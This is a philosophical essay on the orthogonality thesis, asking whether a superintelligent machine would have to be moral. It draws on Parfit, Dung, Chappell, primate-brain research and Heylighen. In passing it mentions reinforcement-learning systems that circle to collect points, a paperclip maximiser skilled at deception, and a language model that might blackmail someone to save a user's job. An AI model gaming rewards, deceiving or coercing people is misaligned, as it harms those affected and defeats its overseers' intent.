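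*Against Coercion* (2026) is more optimistic. It claims that if moral realism is true, a future AI that is a genuine moral agent will align with objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But it also points out that moral agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. If so, knowledge alone doesn't ensure that an agent will obey moral laws.

According to Häggström, the optimist has to assume that there is an objectively true morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and that any such agent that knows it will be compelled to act on it. He is sceptical of this combination, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order, but he thinks we should give it a probability between zero and one, which would lower the risk from superintelligence without eliminating it.

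Even if all three assumptions are true, we might not be safe. If objective morality requires maximizing pleasure, the machine might turn our brains into something that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

The third assumption is a form of moral internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65 per cent of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If these opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would favour both. The true figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

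Many internalists hold only the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Other versions of internalism allow stronger motives to override moral ones.

Dung argues that even the strong version wouldn't protect us. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give her friends sound advice, but feel no inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. Strong internalists usually accept that she could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to do anything. On their view, she may be using "ought" only to report what other people call right, or she may not have fully mastered the word.

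Suppose a superintelligence declares that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies only that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, and Dung remarks, "This is not comforting." As with schmintelligence, the theory restricts how we can describe the machine without making it less dangerous.

A machine that can't make sincere moral judgements could still be better than us at engineering, strategy and deception. An optimist might reply that such a machine is missing something, whereas a superintelligence is supposed to surpass humans in virtually every domain. But this would show at most that the machine didn't fit the definition of superintelligence.

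### Do some abilities require some goals?

The optimist could also drop the claim about what moral judgements mean and argue instead that becoming very good at reasoning tends to cause minds to become morally better. In a short summary of his paper, Dung mentions as evidence that few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, although there were exceptions, perhaps most strikingly Werner Heisenberg. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that language models already understand morality well, which makes them much less prone to exploit badly specified goals.

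The example of the scientists doesn't settle the matter, because they presumably cared about other people to begin with, and their intelligence may only have helped them see what that concern required. A machine without that concern could understand the same facts and be unmoved by them. The evidence about language models doesn't settle it either, because developers train these systems to be helpful as well as to understand.

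The philosopher Peter Railton comes closer to what the critic needs. In a passage that Dung quotes, he proposes that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethically relevant features may have a common root. If so, engineers might be unable to remove the ethical sensitivity without seriously damaging a system's ability to solve problems. Railton supports this partly with evidence about the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, but he doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

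Dung replies that this confuses understanding morality with being motivated by it. A paperclip maximiser might be the best in the world at saying what it ought to do, yet have no reason to do it, because doing it wouldn't produce more paperclips. This is a good answer if Railton means only that the machine would notice ethically relevant features, but a weaker one if the machine has to care about those features to learn to notice them.

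One might also object that humans sometimes change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that our final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons away. This seems doubtful, since a hunger striker can put a political cause above food. He also suggests that machines may differ from us, because the way we train them sets their goals independently of their reasoning.

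According to Dung, undermining the orthogonality thesis requires showing that certain final goals are a precondition for having, or learning, certain abilities. He thinks reinforcement learning gives some evidence that they aren't. Engineers using this method choose a reward function, which is a rule for scoring what a system does, and training adjusts the system to score higher. Almost any reward function can be used, provided that rewards aren't too rare. Systems trained on video games have even learned to collect points by circling forever instead of playing the game as intended.

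He acknowledges that this assumes we can treat the reward function as the system's final goal, which may be reasonable only on an undemanding notion of a goal. Systems trained by other methods may not have goals at all. He also leaves open whether a wide variety of reward functions could produce the ability to solve many complex real-world problems, which a superintelligence would need.

If only a few reward functions could do this, training might produce only a narrow range of goals. But a limit on training is not quite like the limit on heat engines, which applies to every engine however people build it. Engineers might be able to train a machine with one goal until it was highly capable, and then replace that goal with another.

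## Future-Tuesday indifference and other coherent but strange agents

If good planning rules out some final goals, we might expect it to rule out the very strange ones first. Philosophers have invented several agents with bizarre goals, mostly to test theories of rationality, and Bostrom borrows the best known. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a hedonist who cares a great deal about how pleasant or painful his life will be. He cares equally about all his future days, except that he doesn't care at all what he will feel on future Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday.

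During a Tuesday, he minds pain as much as anyone else would. When the surgeon starts cutting, he will badly want it to stop, although the prospect didn't trouble him at all on Monday.

Parfit rules out the mistakes that might explain the choice. The man knows that the operation will hurt much more on Tuesday. He agrees that the person who suffers then will be just as much him. He also knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar, with an arbitrary name. He has no other belief that might justify his indifference, so he isn't doing penance, toughening himself up or hoping that great suffering will make him wise. Parfit calls the indifference "a bare fact". He concludes that the man is irrational, because he prefers the worse of two pains only because it will be on a Tuesday.

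### Irrational ends and flawless plans

Parfit is arguing against Hume, who thought that a desire is unreasonable only if it involves a mistaken belief. Hume held that it is not "contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to accept one's own ruin to spare a stranger a moment's discomfort. He could criticise Parfit's hedonist for believing that somebody else would feel Tuesday's pain, but the hedonist makes no such mistake, so a follower of Hume has no grounds for calling his indifference unreasonable.

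Parfit distinguishes three theories of what we have most reason to do:

- The instrumental theory: whatever would best fulfil our present desires.
- The deliberative theory: whatever would best achieve what we would want if we knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences.
- The critical theory: whatever would best fulfil those of our present desires that are not irrational, provided we know the facts, think clearly and don't lack any desire that reason requires.

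Parfit defends the critical theory. Suppose that someone has a Doomsday Machine and, after thinking clearly, still prefers the end of the world to a scratched finger. The deliberative theory implies that it would be rational for him to switch the machine on, and Parfit thinks we may well reject the theory for that reason.

Parfit doesn't want to condemn every odd desire. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and neither group is irrational. He thinks the charge of irrationality is most plausible when someone draws an arbitrary line between equally bad pains. Another of his imaginary characters gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home but won't help those a mile and a quarter away, because he really does care less about them.

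A desire for paperclips would fall under a different principle of Parfit's, that it is irrational to desire something that is in no respect worth desiring. He is more lenient about whims. Thomas Nagel imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon just because he likes the idea, and Parfit calls this an excellent whim. A passing wish for a mountain of paperclips might be a similar whim, but it is hard to see how that could justify giving up everything else for them.

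Bostrom quotes the case of the hedonist for nearly the opposite purpose. He takes no stand on whether the man is irrational, but says the man could still have "impeccable instrumental rationality". For example, he might compare every hospital in the country, predict the waiting lists correctly and secure the last free bed on a Tuesday. He may lack the sensitivity to objective reasons that full rationality requires, but this doesn't make him unintelligent in Bostrom's sense. So the orthogonality thesis would be unaffected even if Parfit were right that some final goals are irrational.

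Bostrom's argument requires more of the example than Parfit's does, though. Parfit wants a theory of rationality to condemn a certain pattern of concern, and a theory could do so even if nobody could have that pattern. He admits that his hedonist is purely imaginary, and he supports his verdict by comparing the man with ordinary people who care less about pain the further off it is. Bostrom needs it to be possible for such a man to exist and plan flawlessly. If the indifference impaired his planning, the case would be evidence against orthogonality.

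### Caligula

In *Morality in Living* (1999), Allan Gibbard reviews lectures by Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher who holds that some moral judgements are true from every possible agent's point of view. Gibbard describes an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the notoriously cruel Roman emperor, who wants above all to make other people suffer. Like Parfit's hedonist, he is coherent but has strange desires. He knows the facts, his desires do not conflict, and he reasons well about how to get what he wants. If he is possible, an agent can be coherent and know the facts without being decent.

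The Caligula example also bears on the suggestion that an agent must be sensitive to suffering to understand people well. Caligula would have to be extremely sensitive to it, because torturing people effectively requires knowing what hurts them. He notices everything a kind person would notice but responds in the opposite way. So even if predicting people well required a strong interest in how they feel, that interest might not be kind.

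The philosopher Sharon Street calls characters like these "ideally coherent eccentrics", and in 2009 she published a defence of Future-Tuesday indifference. Street is a Humean constructivist. Roughly, she thinks that what people have reason to do depends on what they themselves value. If nothing Caligula values counts against torture, her view seems to imply that he has no reason to refrain from it, which many people find hard to accept. A commenter on a post by the philosophy blogger exapologist (2013), who finds some features of her view appealing but remains undecided, reports that Street replies in part by setting aside certain linguistic intuitions.

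Such agents would be easier to defend if they stopped seeming irrational once we knew them better. Street argues that this is true of the man who is indifferent to Tuesdays.

### Street's detailed version

Richard Yetter Chappell describes and criticises her argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). On his account, she imagines the man's life in vivid detail and then asks whether he is still so obviously irrational.

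If he cares about pain as soon as Tuesday arrives, he is repeatedly in conflict with himself. Before each Tuesday he arranges agony for that day to avoid some lesser pain later, and when the day comes he tries to undo what he arranged. Chappell says it is almost as if a new agent took over his body once a week, which makes the case harder to judge. We may disapprove of the man's plans on Monday because they resemble cruelty to someone else rather than because they are imprudent.

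Street therefore also considers a man, Indy, whose indifference continues through Tuesday itself. Perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history, Indy goes through a regular psychological cycle, one part of which happens to coincide with Tuesdays. During that part he becomes detached from pain, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the heat of hot coals. He still has the sensation but remains calm and doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way. On other days he feels equally calm about any pain that is due on a Tuesday.

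Given this, Indy's choice of a Tuesday operation seems sensible, because anyone who became calm about pain one day a week would be wise to schedule painful treatment for that day.

But Indy differs from Parfit's hedonist, who suffers on Tuesdays just as he does on other days and chooses Tuesday for his pain only because it is Tuesday. Chappell adds that Indy doesn't really care about the date. If someone locked him in a dungeon with no way of telling what day it was, he might notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. He prefers to have pains when they won't make him suffer, which is a common preference.

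Chappell proposes a test in which a machine can give Indy any experience, and he has to choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, the machine will do whatever it takes to prevent his usual detachment, such as convincing him that it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and the question had never come up before. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable. Chappell concludes that genuine Future-Tuesday indifference seems as irrational as ever.

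This seems a good objection to the claim that detail makes the indifference rational, but it does much less to show that the indifference is impossible. Someone who chose Tuesday in Chappell's test would seem mad to us, though he might be perfectly right about what the machine would do to him.

Chappell's preferred agent also differs from Parfit's in that his psychology stays the same all week. He is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday, provided he knows what day it is. Parfit's hedonist suffers normally on Tuesdays without a machine to make him do so, but his concerns change every Tuesday.

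The story of Indy shows a risk in testing whether a paperclip maximiser is conceivable by imagining its life in detail. We might find the machine easier to understand if we imagined that it felt a thrill whenever it made a paperclip. But then it might want the thrills and make paperclips to get them. In that case, the extra detail would have made the goal easier to understand by replacing it with a different one.

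### Paying twice to end up where he started

The conflict between the agent's preferences on Monday and on Tuesday looks like the hidden incompatibility that critics of orthogonality need. An agent that keeps undoing its own plans doesn't seem to be a flawless planner.

Suppose that Parfit's hedonist is due to have 1 unit of pain on Wednesday, and that he values a coin as much as avoiding a tenth of a unit of pain. On Monday someone offers, for 1 coin, to replace Wednesday's pain with 100 units of pain on Tuesday evening. He doesn't care about the coming Tuesday, so he pays. On Tuesday morning he does care about that day, and the same person offers to reverse the exchange for another coin. He pays again. He is now 2 coins poorer and still faces the original pain on Wednesday.

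The costs can be set out in units of pain, with each coin counted as 0.1.

| What he does | Pain on Tuesday | Pain on Wednesday | Coins paid | Cost as he sees it on Monday | Cost as he sees it on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the exchange | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exchanges and leaves it | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 100.1 |
| Exchanges and changes back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

On both days, he would rather have refused the exchange than paid to make it and then reverse it. If he accepts the same offers every week, he will lose 104 coins in a year and get nothing for them.

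The example assumes that on Tuesday morning he already cares about Tuesday evening. If he cares only about present pain, he will pay to change back when the pain starts, so he will suffer some of it as well as lose the coins.

Philosophers and economists have long used stories of this kind to argue that certain preferences are irrational. But the man in this one plans badly only if he also fails, on Monday, to foresee what he will do on Tuesday. A planner who can predict what surgeons and hospital managers will do ought to be able to predict what he will do himself. He will realise that the exchange won't last, because he will change his mind in the morning. His choice is therefore between a cost of 1 and a cost of 1.2, so he refuses the exchange and keeps his money.

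The exchange becomes attractive again if he can also commit himself in advance, by paying the surgeon on Monday to ignore anything he says on Tuesday. It costs him 0.1, plus 0.1 for each extra coin, so he would pay nearly 9 more coins to make it irreversible. He then can't pay to go back. He will have 100 units of pain and will bitterly regret the arrangement while the pain lasts, but he will have got exactly what he wanted on Monday.

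A man who remains indifferent when Tuesday comes avoids the problem without needing foresight or commitment. On Tuesday morning he still counts the 100 units as nothing, so he has no reason to pay the second coin and never wishes he had kept the first.

If Parfit's hedonist could alter his own mind, he might make himself indifferent to Tuesdays even while living through them. Agents generally have an instrumental reason to protect their final goals, as Bostrom argues and as Gandhi's refusal of the pill illustrates. On Monday, the hedonist expects his Tuesday self to interfere with his plans, so he has a reason to remove the concern he will feel the next day. He doesn't seem to have a comparable reason to start caring about future Tuesdays, because even on a Tuesday, the only Tuesday he cares about is the present one. So if he could redesign himself, his concern for the present Tuesday might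 not last long, but his indifference to future Tuesdays could persist.

The paperclip maximiser doesn't face this difficulty at all if it counts paperclips equally whenever they exist. Let *V*ₜ(*o*) be the value that an agent gives to an outcome *o* when it chooses at time *t*. The hedonist gets into trouble because his ranking of the same two outcomes changes between Monday and Tuesday, although he has learned nothing new. For the maximiser,

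*V*ₜ(*o*) = the total number of paperclips in *o*

for every *t*. Once it has exchanged 1 paperclip on Wednesday for 100 on Tuesday, it will be just as happy with the bargain on Tuesday. It will change course if it discovers that the factory has run out of wire, but that is what a good planner should do. Caligula is safe in the same way, as long as he cares about suffering equally whenever it occurs.

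We could design a machine that ignores the paperclips it expects to make on future Tuesdays but counts them normally when the day arrives. It would have the hedonist's problem. An agent with much less peculiar concerns can have the same problem. Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about whatever comes later. He would choose 3 weeks of pain in 13 months over 2 weeks of pain in 11 months, because half of 3 is less than 2. Two months later, both ordeals are less than a year away, and he would pay to switch to the shorter one. A ranking that depends on when the agent chooses therefore exposes it to this kind of loss, whether its goal is strange or ordinary.

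Many real people care less about pain the further off it is, and some of them plan very well. This suggests that shifting concerns are compatible with at least a human level of skill. On Monday, however, the hedonist can't secure what he most wants unless he has some way to bind himself, a problem that a timeless paperclip goal doesn't create. A critic might call this an inefficiency that comes with the goal and count it against the strong orthogonality thesis. A defender might answer that it is only part of the difficulty of what the man is trying to do.

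### Would a better reasoner drop the indifference?

Even if the hedonist can plan without losing money, he might reason his way out of his indifference. Bentham's Bulldog, who compared the paperclip maximiser to a genius who rejects evolution, thinks a fully rational hedonist would recognise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would begin to care about all his pains equally. On this view, a machine vastly cleverer than any human would likewise realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and that paperclips aren't.

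Chappell responded by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality, which corresponds roughly to intelligence, means following processes that we can describe without saying which goals are good, such as weighing competing evidence and avoiding incoherence. Substantive rationality, which corresponds roughly to wisdom, means responding correctly to the reasons there really are. The hedonist could be procedurally perfect and still lack wisdom. So although Chappell accepts moral realism and agrees with Bentham's Bulldog that the indifference is irrational, he doesn't expect intelligence to cure it.

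To explain why, he compares the possible systems of belief to a spider's web with many clusters, each a coherent and defensible set of views. Reasoning takes us from wherever we start towards a nearby cluster. Nothing distinguishes the true cluster from the false ones, so someone who starts in the wrong place may never reach it, however well they reason. Bentham's Bulldog replies that reasoning makes our views coherent and also lets us grasp truths we hadn't seen.

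One of his reasons is that a machine able to conquer the world would have to learn a great deal of mathematics, along with truths about what is possible and necessary. He thinks that if it could discover these, it could discover moral truths too. Chappell doubts this, because false views about possibility may turn out to be incoherent, whereas false moral views don't seem to be. And unlike a mistake in arithmetic, the hedonist's indifference never makes his predictions about Tuesday less accurate.

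Bentham's Bulldog also argues that although evolution shaped us to breed, it gave us a general ability to reason, which lets us see that Future-Tuesday indifference is irrational. This argument is less persuasive because, as far as we know, nobody has ever been indifferent to future Tuesdays and then given it up after thinking about it. We began by caring about our Tuesdays, so our confidence that the hedonist is wrong may reflect that starting point.

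Parfit doesn't claim that the man would change. He considers someone who defends the deliberative theory by saying that irrational desires wouldn't survive ideal deliberation. If the defender means that nobody with such desires could count as thinking clearly, his claim is true by definition, and he first has to decide which desires are irrational. If he is predicting what would happen to people who think clearly and know the facts, Parfit says that the claim's truth is "hard to predict".

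Anyone who claims that a superintelligence would be fully rational, and so would abandon a pointless goal, faces the same choice. If full rationality excludes pointless goals by definition, we need another argument to show that an excellent planner must be fully rational. Otherwise, the claim is a prediction about how certain minds would develop, and we can't tell from the example of the hedonist whether it is true.

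Suppose, though, that the prediction is right about him. He already cares about pain on six days of the week, and feels it keenly on the seventh. He might come to find the exception silly and drop it, just as someone who gives to flood victims might be embarrassed to notice that he gives nothing to those more than a mile away. A paperclip maximiser that has never cared about pain or pleasure has no such concern to extend.

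Bentham's Bulldog would say that a paperclip maximiser could come to care about something other than paperclips, because anyone who experiences pleasure can tell that it is good. But a machine that enjoys its experiences already likes something other than paperclips, so it may never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. A machine without enjoyable experiences would have to learn from books that pleasure is worth pursuing, and then care about what it had read.

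## Does intelligence depend on social motivation? The evidence from evolution

Human adults learned most of what they know from other people, including language, arithmetic and how to find food. Small children also seem to enjoy contact with other people for its own sake. A one-year-old will point at a passing dog just so that her mother looks at it too. A critic of orthogonality might suggest that high general intelligence arises only in creatures that want to cooperate, share attention and learn from others, so an asocial genius such as a superintelligent paperclip maximiser isn't a real possibility.

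This would be a hidden incompatibility, a conflict between two traits that doesn't show in their descriptions but prevents one mind from having both. The argument might go like this:

1. To become highly intelligent, a mind has to learn from other minds and cooperate with them.
2. It will do this only if it cares, for its own sake, about other minds or about sharing things with them.
3. A pure paperclip maximiser cares for its own sake about nothing but paperclips.
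4. So a pure paperclip maximiser can't become highly intelligent.

The second premise needs some defence, because a spy can learn a language from people he despises, and a paperclip maximiser could study human engineering to make more paperclips. The critic could reply that an agent must already be clever to see the point of such study. A baby can't see how useful language will be later in life, so she has to find other people interesting before she learns to talk.

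### Three ways in which traits can go together

Even if every highly intelligent creature so far has been social, the reason could be any of these:

- Common selection history: the same circumstances favoured both traits, or one trait favoured the evolution of the other. Arctic foxes have white winter coats and small ears, because snow favours the one and cold the other.
- Shared mechanism: in the creatures we know, one structure or process does both jobs. The human throat, for example, carries both food and air.
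- Constitutive dependence: nothing could have one trait without the other, whatever it was made of and however it came about. No person or program can be good at chess without being able to make legal moves.

A common history or a shared mechanism can explain why two traits nearly always occur together without making it impossible to have only one of them. A white fox with large ears might get cold, but it is clearly possible. After some throat operations, patients breathe through an opening in the neck that is separate from the passage they use for swallowing. To show that an asocial genius is impossible, the critic would have to establish either that intelligence constitutively depends on social motivation or that a limit like the one on heat engines rules out such a mind.

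### Crusoe and Man Friday

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey was puzzled that apes reason impressively in the laboratory but hardly seem to need to in the wild. He watched gorillas in the Virunga mountains for two months and saw that they had plenty of food, few predators and little to do except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, but they learn this seemingly ingenious technique by trial and error or by copying one another.

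Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, proposed that the higher primates need their intelligence mainly to deal with each other. He suggested that Robinson Crusoe's life on his island became really difficult only when Man Friday arrived. A social animal benefits from keeping its group together and also from outmanoeuvring the other members. It has to predict how they will respond to its actions, on evidence that keeps changing, much as a chess player looks ahead through possible moves.

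Humphrey thought this could make a species cleverer and cleverer. If the animals that outwit their companions have more offspring, the next generation will face cleverer companions, and so on. He called this a ratchet. It would stop when social life took up too much time, since an animal that socialises all morning has to be twice as productive in the afternoon.

Robin Dunbar later looked for the effect by comparing the neocortex ratios of primate species, as the anthropologist Alex DeCasien recounts in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*. This ratio is the size of the neocortex, a region involved in learning, memory and processing information, divided by the size of the rest of the brain. Species that live in larger groups tended to have higher ratios, while the proportion of fruit in their diet made no difference. The idea that complex social life drove the growth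 of primate brains became known as the social brain hypothesis.

The pressure that Humphrey describes would act on schemers as well as on friends, so it isn't obvious that any of this requires kindness. He adds that sympathy, a tendency to make another's goals partly one's own, usually tempers the selfishness of social animals, and that the comparison of social interaction with chess leaves this out. But he treats sympathy as a further adaptation to group life, not as something an animal needs to calculate. On his account, intelligence and sympathy share a selection history. Gibbard's Caligula, who notices everything that a kind person would notice, could presumably still be very good at the social interaction that Humphrey compares with chess.

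Humphrey thinks that social intelligence misleads people when they deal with things that aren't social. A gambler who keeps betting on red because he has lost on it so often acts as if the roulette wheel might give in to persistence. If Humphrey is right, a mind without this habit might reason better than ours about inanimate things. He also mentions two possible exceptions to his theory. Wolves may have complex societies without being correspondingly intelligent, and orangutans may be more intelligent than their social lives would suggest. He was reluctant to draw conclusions from either, because there was no agreed way to measure social complexity or intelligence.

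### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

The psychologist Michael Tomasello gives cooperation a more direct role. He and his colleagues use the term "shared intentionality" for the ability and motivation to form joint goals and attend to things together. When a toddler and her father build a tower of bricks, each knows that they are both trying to build it. Moll and Tomasello (2007) argue that regularly taking part in such activities leads children to develop uniquely powerful ways of representing the world. If they are right, much of what is special about human thinking develops from a social motive.

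Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested part of this account in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should do better than apes on every kind of task. If humans instead have special social skills for learning from their culture, children who haven't yet been to school should do better on social tasks but about the same on physical ones.

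The researchers gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, all living in sanctuaries or care centres, and to 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as its container moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze, and working out what a person was trying and failing to do. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests, spread over several days.

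| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, correct answers | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks, correct answers | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

Participants could guess the answers to some tasks but not to others, so the pattern of results matters more than the percentages. Chimpanzees beat the children at using the stick, adding quantities and following rewards that changed places. The children beat both ape species on five of the six social tasks. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that an analysis of the correlations between scores found no factor of general intelligence.

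A human ran all the tests, which may have made the social tasks easier for the children, although the apes had grown up in close contact with human carers. The tests also measured skills rather than motives. A child who follows your gaze may be interested in you, or only in what you are looking at.

The evidence seems mixed. The chimpanzees matched the children on physical tasks but scored about half as well on social ones, so at this level, skill with objects doesn't depend on a human child's skill with people. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested 96 animals from six species and found something similar: species that typically live in larger groups did better on the social measures but not on the non-social one. But adult humans understand the physical world far better than any chimpanzee does, and Herrmann and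 her colleagues think this is largely because children can absorb what others already know. They suggest that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

That is a good reason to think that *humans* become intelligent through social motives, which would be a shared mechanism. But other learners may not need the motive. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, acquire most of their knowledge by predicting missing or next words in huge numbers of human texts. Training adjusts the model whenever it predicts poorly, so the model doesn't first have to be interested in people. These systems do depend on cooperation, because the texts wouldn't exist without it, but a machine can learn from the texts without sharing the motives of the people who cooperated to write them. This answers the point about the baby, at least for learners that somebody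 else trains.

### Fruit or friends

The social brain hypothesis is less secure than it once seemed. DeCasien noticed that published studies disagreed about which primates had the largest brains for their body size. In one study it was monogamous species, and in another it was species in which several males and several females live and mate together, yet both results were presented as support for the hypothesis. The studies had used different species, so she and her colleagues collected a much larger sample.

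DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, also took account of how the species are related. If ten kinds of monkey all eat fruit and have large brains because they inherited both traits from a single ancestor, they are closer to one piece of evidence than ten. After allowing for this and for body size, the researchers found that fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters, and that neither group size nor mating system explained the differences that remained.

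DeCasien suggests two reasons. Fruit ripens in different places at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and eating it may take more thought than eating leaves. Fruit also provides more energy, which a large brain needs. She is more cautious about humans, whose brains weigh 1,300 to 1,400 grams, compared with at most 450 for a chimpanzee. Perhaps inventing tools made our ancestors' brains grow, and the larger brains only later became useful for dealing with other people.

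Later studies have partly restored the role of social life. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) conclude that *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* reports that body size, group size and fruit-eating together best predict whole-brain size, while group size and the size of the rest of the brain best predict neocortex size. *Why big brains?* finds that brain size in primates is linked most consistently to diet, but it also finds some links to two measures of sociality. Among carnivores, its data suggest that ecology matters rather than sociality. The World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017) quotes DeCasien herself as saying that foraging, social structure and cognition probably evolved together.

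Even if the social brain hypothesis were entirely correct, it would only weakly support the case against orthogonality. These studies measure the size of brains and groups, not intelligence or concern for others, and members of a large group may be hostile to each other. More importantly, the studies are about what caused brains to grow. If living in groups was the cause, intelligence and social motivation would have a common selection history, but the same intelligence might still have come about in another way. The findings on diet suggest that there may have been another way even among primates.

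### Octopuses and psychopaths

Octopuses are the usual example of animals that evolved intelligence without being social. Most species live largely alone, and many live for only a year or two. The mother typically dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so the young don't learn from her. Yet octopuses can open jars, find their way around and solve unfamiliar puzzles to get food. A common octopus has roughly half a billion neurons, more than a rat.

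Octopuses show that a fair amount of flexible problem-solving can evolve without much social motivation. They don't show that human-level intelligence can, because no octopus has come close to it. A defender of the social hypothesis might say we should expect this, since each octopus has to start again from nothing. But octopuses have short lives, no access to what earlier octopuses found out, and no wish for company, and we can't tell from them how much each of these matters.

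People with strong psychopathic traits tend to be callous, manipulative and lacking in remorse. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found only a very weak relationship between psychopathy and measured intelligence, slightly negative on average. Even a correlation of −0.1 would mean that psychopathy accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation in test scores (the square of the correlation). If intelligence depended closely on caring about others, people with strong psychopathic traits should be much less intelligent than everyone else.

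This is fairly strong evidence that a person can be intelligent without much concern for others. But it isn't evidence about minds with no social motives, because psychopaths may still want admiration or influence, and as children they learned to talk from people who looked after them. Intelligence tests also don't measure everything that Bostrom means by intelligence. Someone might be good at abstract puzzles and still wreck his life through impulsiveness, which often goes with psychopathy. Railton relied partly on deficits of this sort when he suggested that ethical sensitivity and problem-solving have a common basis. But impulsiveness is not the same as callousness, so a callous, patient person who plans well would be a better test of his suggestion than an impulsive one.

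### Damasio's patients

A critic might argue instead that intelligence depends on feelings in general. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. His best-known patient, whom he called Elliot, did well on intelligence tests after surgeons removed a brain tumour, but he made disastrous decisions about work and money and described his own misfortunes with almost no emotion. When Damasio offered another patient two dates for his next appointment, he spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the likely weather.

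Damasio and his colleagues also had patients choose cards from four decks. Two decks offered big wins but even bigger losses, while the other two offered smaller wins but were profitable in the long run. Healthy people gradually moved to the profitable decks, but the patients went on choosing the losing ones. Damasio proposed that bodily feelings normally mark some options as promising and others as dangerous before we have thought them through. Other researchers doubt that bodily feelings are needed to explain the results. The patients may instead find it hard to abandon a choice that has paid off before.

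Even if Damasio is right that people can't plan well without feelings, it doesn't follow that planning well requires concern for other people. The man with the two dates needed a way to recognise that either would do and that further comparison wasn't worth the time. A paperclip maximiser could do this by estimating how many paperclips it would lose by thinking longer. If another half hour of thought would use electricity that could make 50 paperclips, and a better plan would gain at most 2 more, it should stop and pick a date.

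The patients give us some reason to believe that a planner needs a quick way of evaluating its options, but not that it needs any particular final goal. Elliot's trouble was that he could no longer act sensibly on what he wanted, not that he wanted the wrong things.

### Values as a filter

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel uses a related idea against orthogonality in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. An animal's sense of taste makes it spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it, doing in advance what natural selection would otherwise have done. Evolution has added many more mechanisms like this, including pain, fear and curiosity, and organisms never combine them into a single score. These mechanisms also guide perception, so an animal notices a predator and ignores most of the background. Heylighen concludes that prediction and evaluation are inseparable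 in living things.

Heylighen extends this to machines through the frame problem, which is the difficulty of deciding what is relevant without first examining everything. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and he assumes a game lasts about 60 turns. That gives 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, sequences of moves, more than any computer could examine. In the real world, the possibilities are unlimited. An agent therefore needs values to direct its attention, and Heylighen thinks an agent with one rigid goal would be overwhelmed. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, for instance, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and so on without end.

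He argues that language models avoid the problem because they learn human values along with human knowledge. If you asked one to design a system that maximises paperclip production, its design would not use human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

Heylighen is surely right that an intelligent agent can't examine everything, but that doesn't mean the agent needs many final goals, or humane ones. Instead of examining 4 × 10^88 sequences, a strong chess program estimates which positions are promising and concentrates on those. It can learn these estimates from winning and losing, and they all serve a single goal. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn to notice rust and ignore sunsets, because rust affects its output. Arbital made the same point about curiosity.

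He might reply that chess is a poor guide to the world because it has fixed rules and a clear result. Progress is much harder to judge in politics or biology, and an agent there might need many different learned values to keep it on course. That may well be true, but those values could all be instrumental, like a general's interest in bridges. The list of possible obstacles is endless, but people who run paperclip factories can't foresee them all either, and they still make paperclips. A dangerous machine would only have to handle obstacles better than the people opposing it.

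The argument about language models is also weaker than it looks. Human texts depict murderers and swindlers as well as decent people, and a system that can write a convincing crime novel has to work out what the murderer would do next. Heylighen accepts that people may ask a model for help making a bomb, that a model might resort to blackmail to save a user's job, and that developers have to train models not to do such things. If knowledge and good values were inseparable, this training would be unnecessary. At most, then, knowledge and good values share a mechanism, because a particular way of learning produces both.

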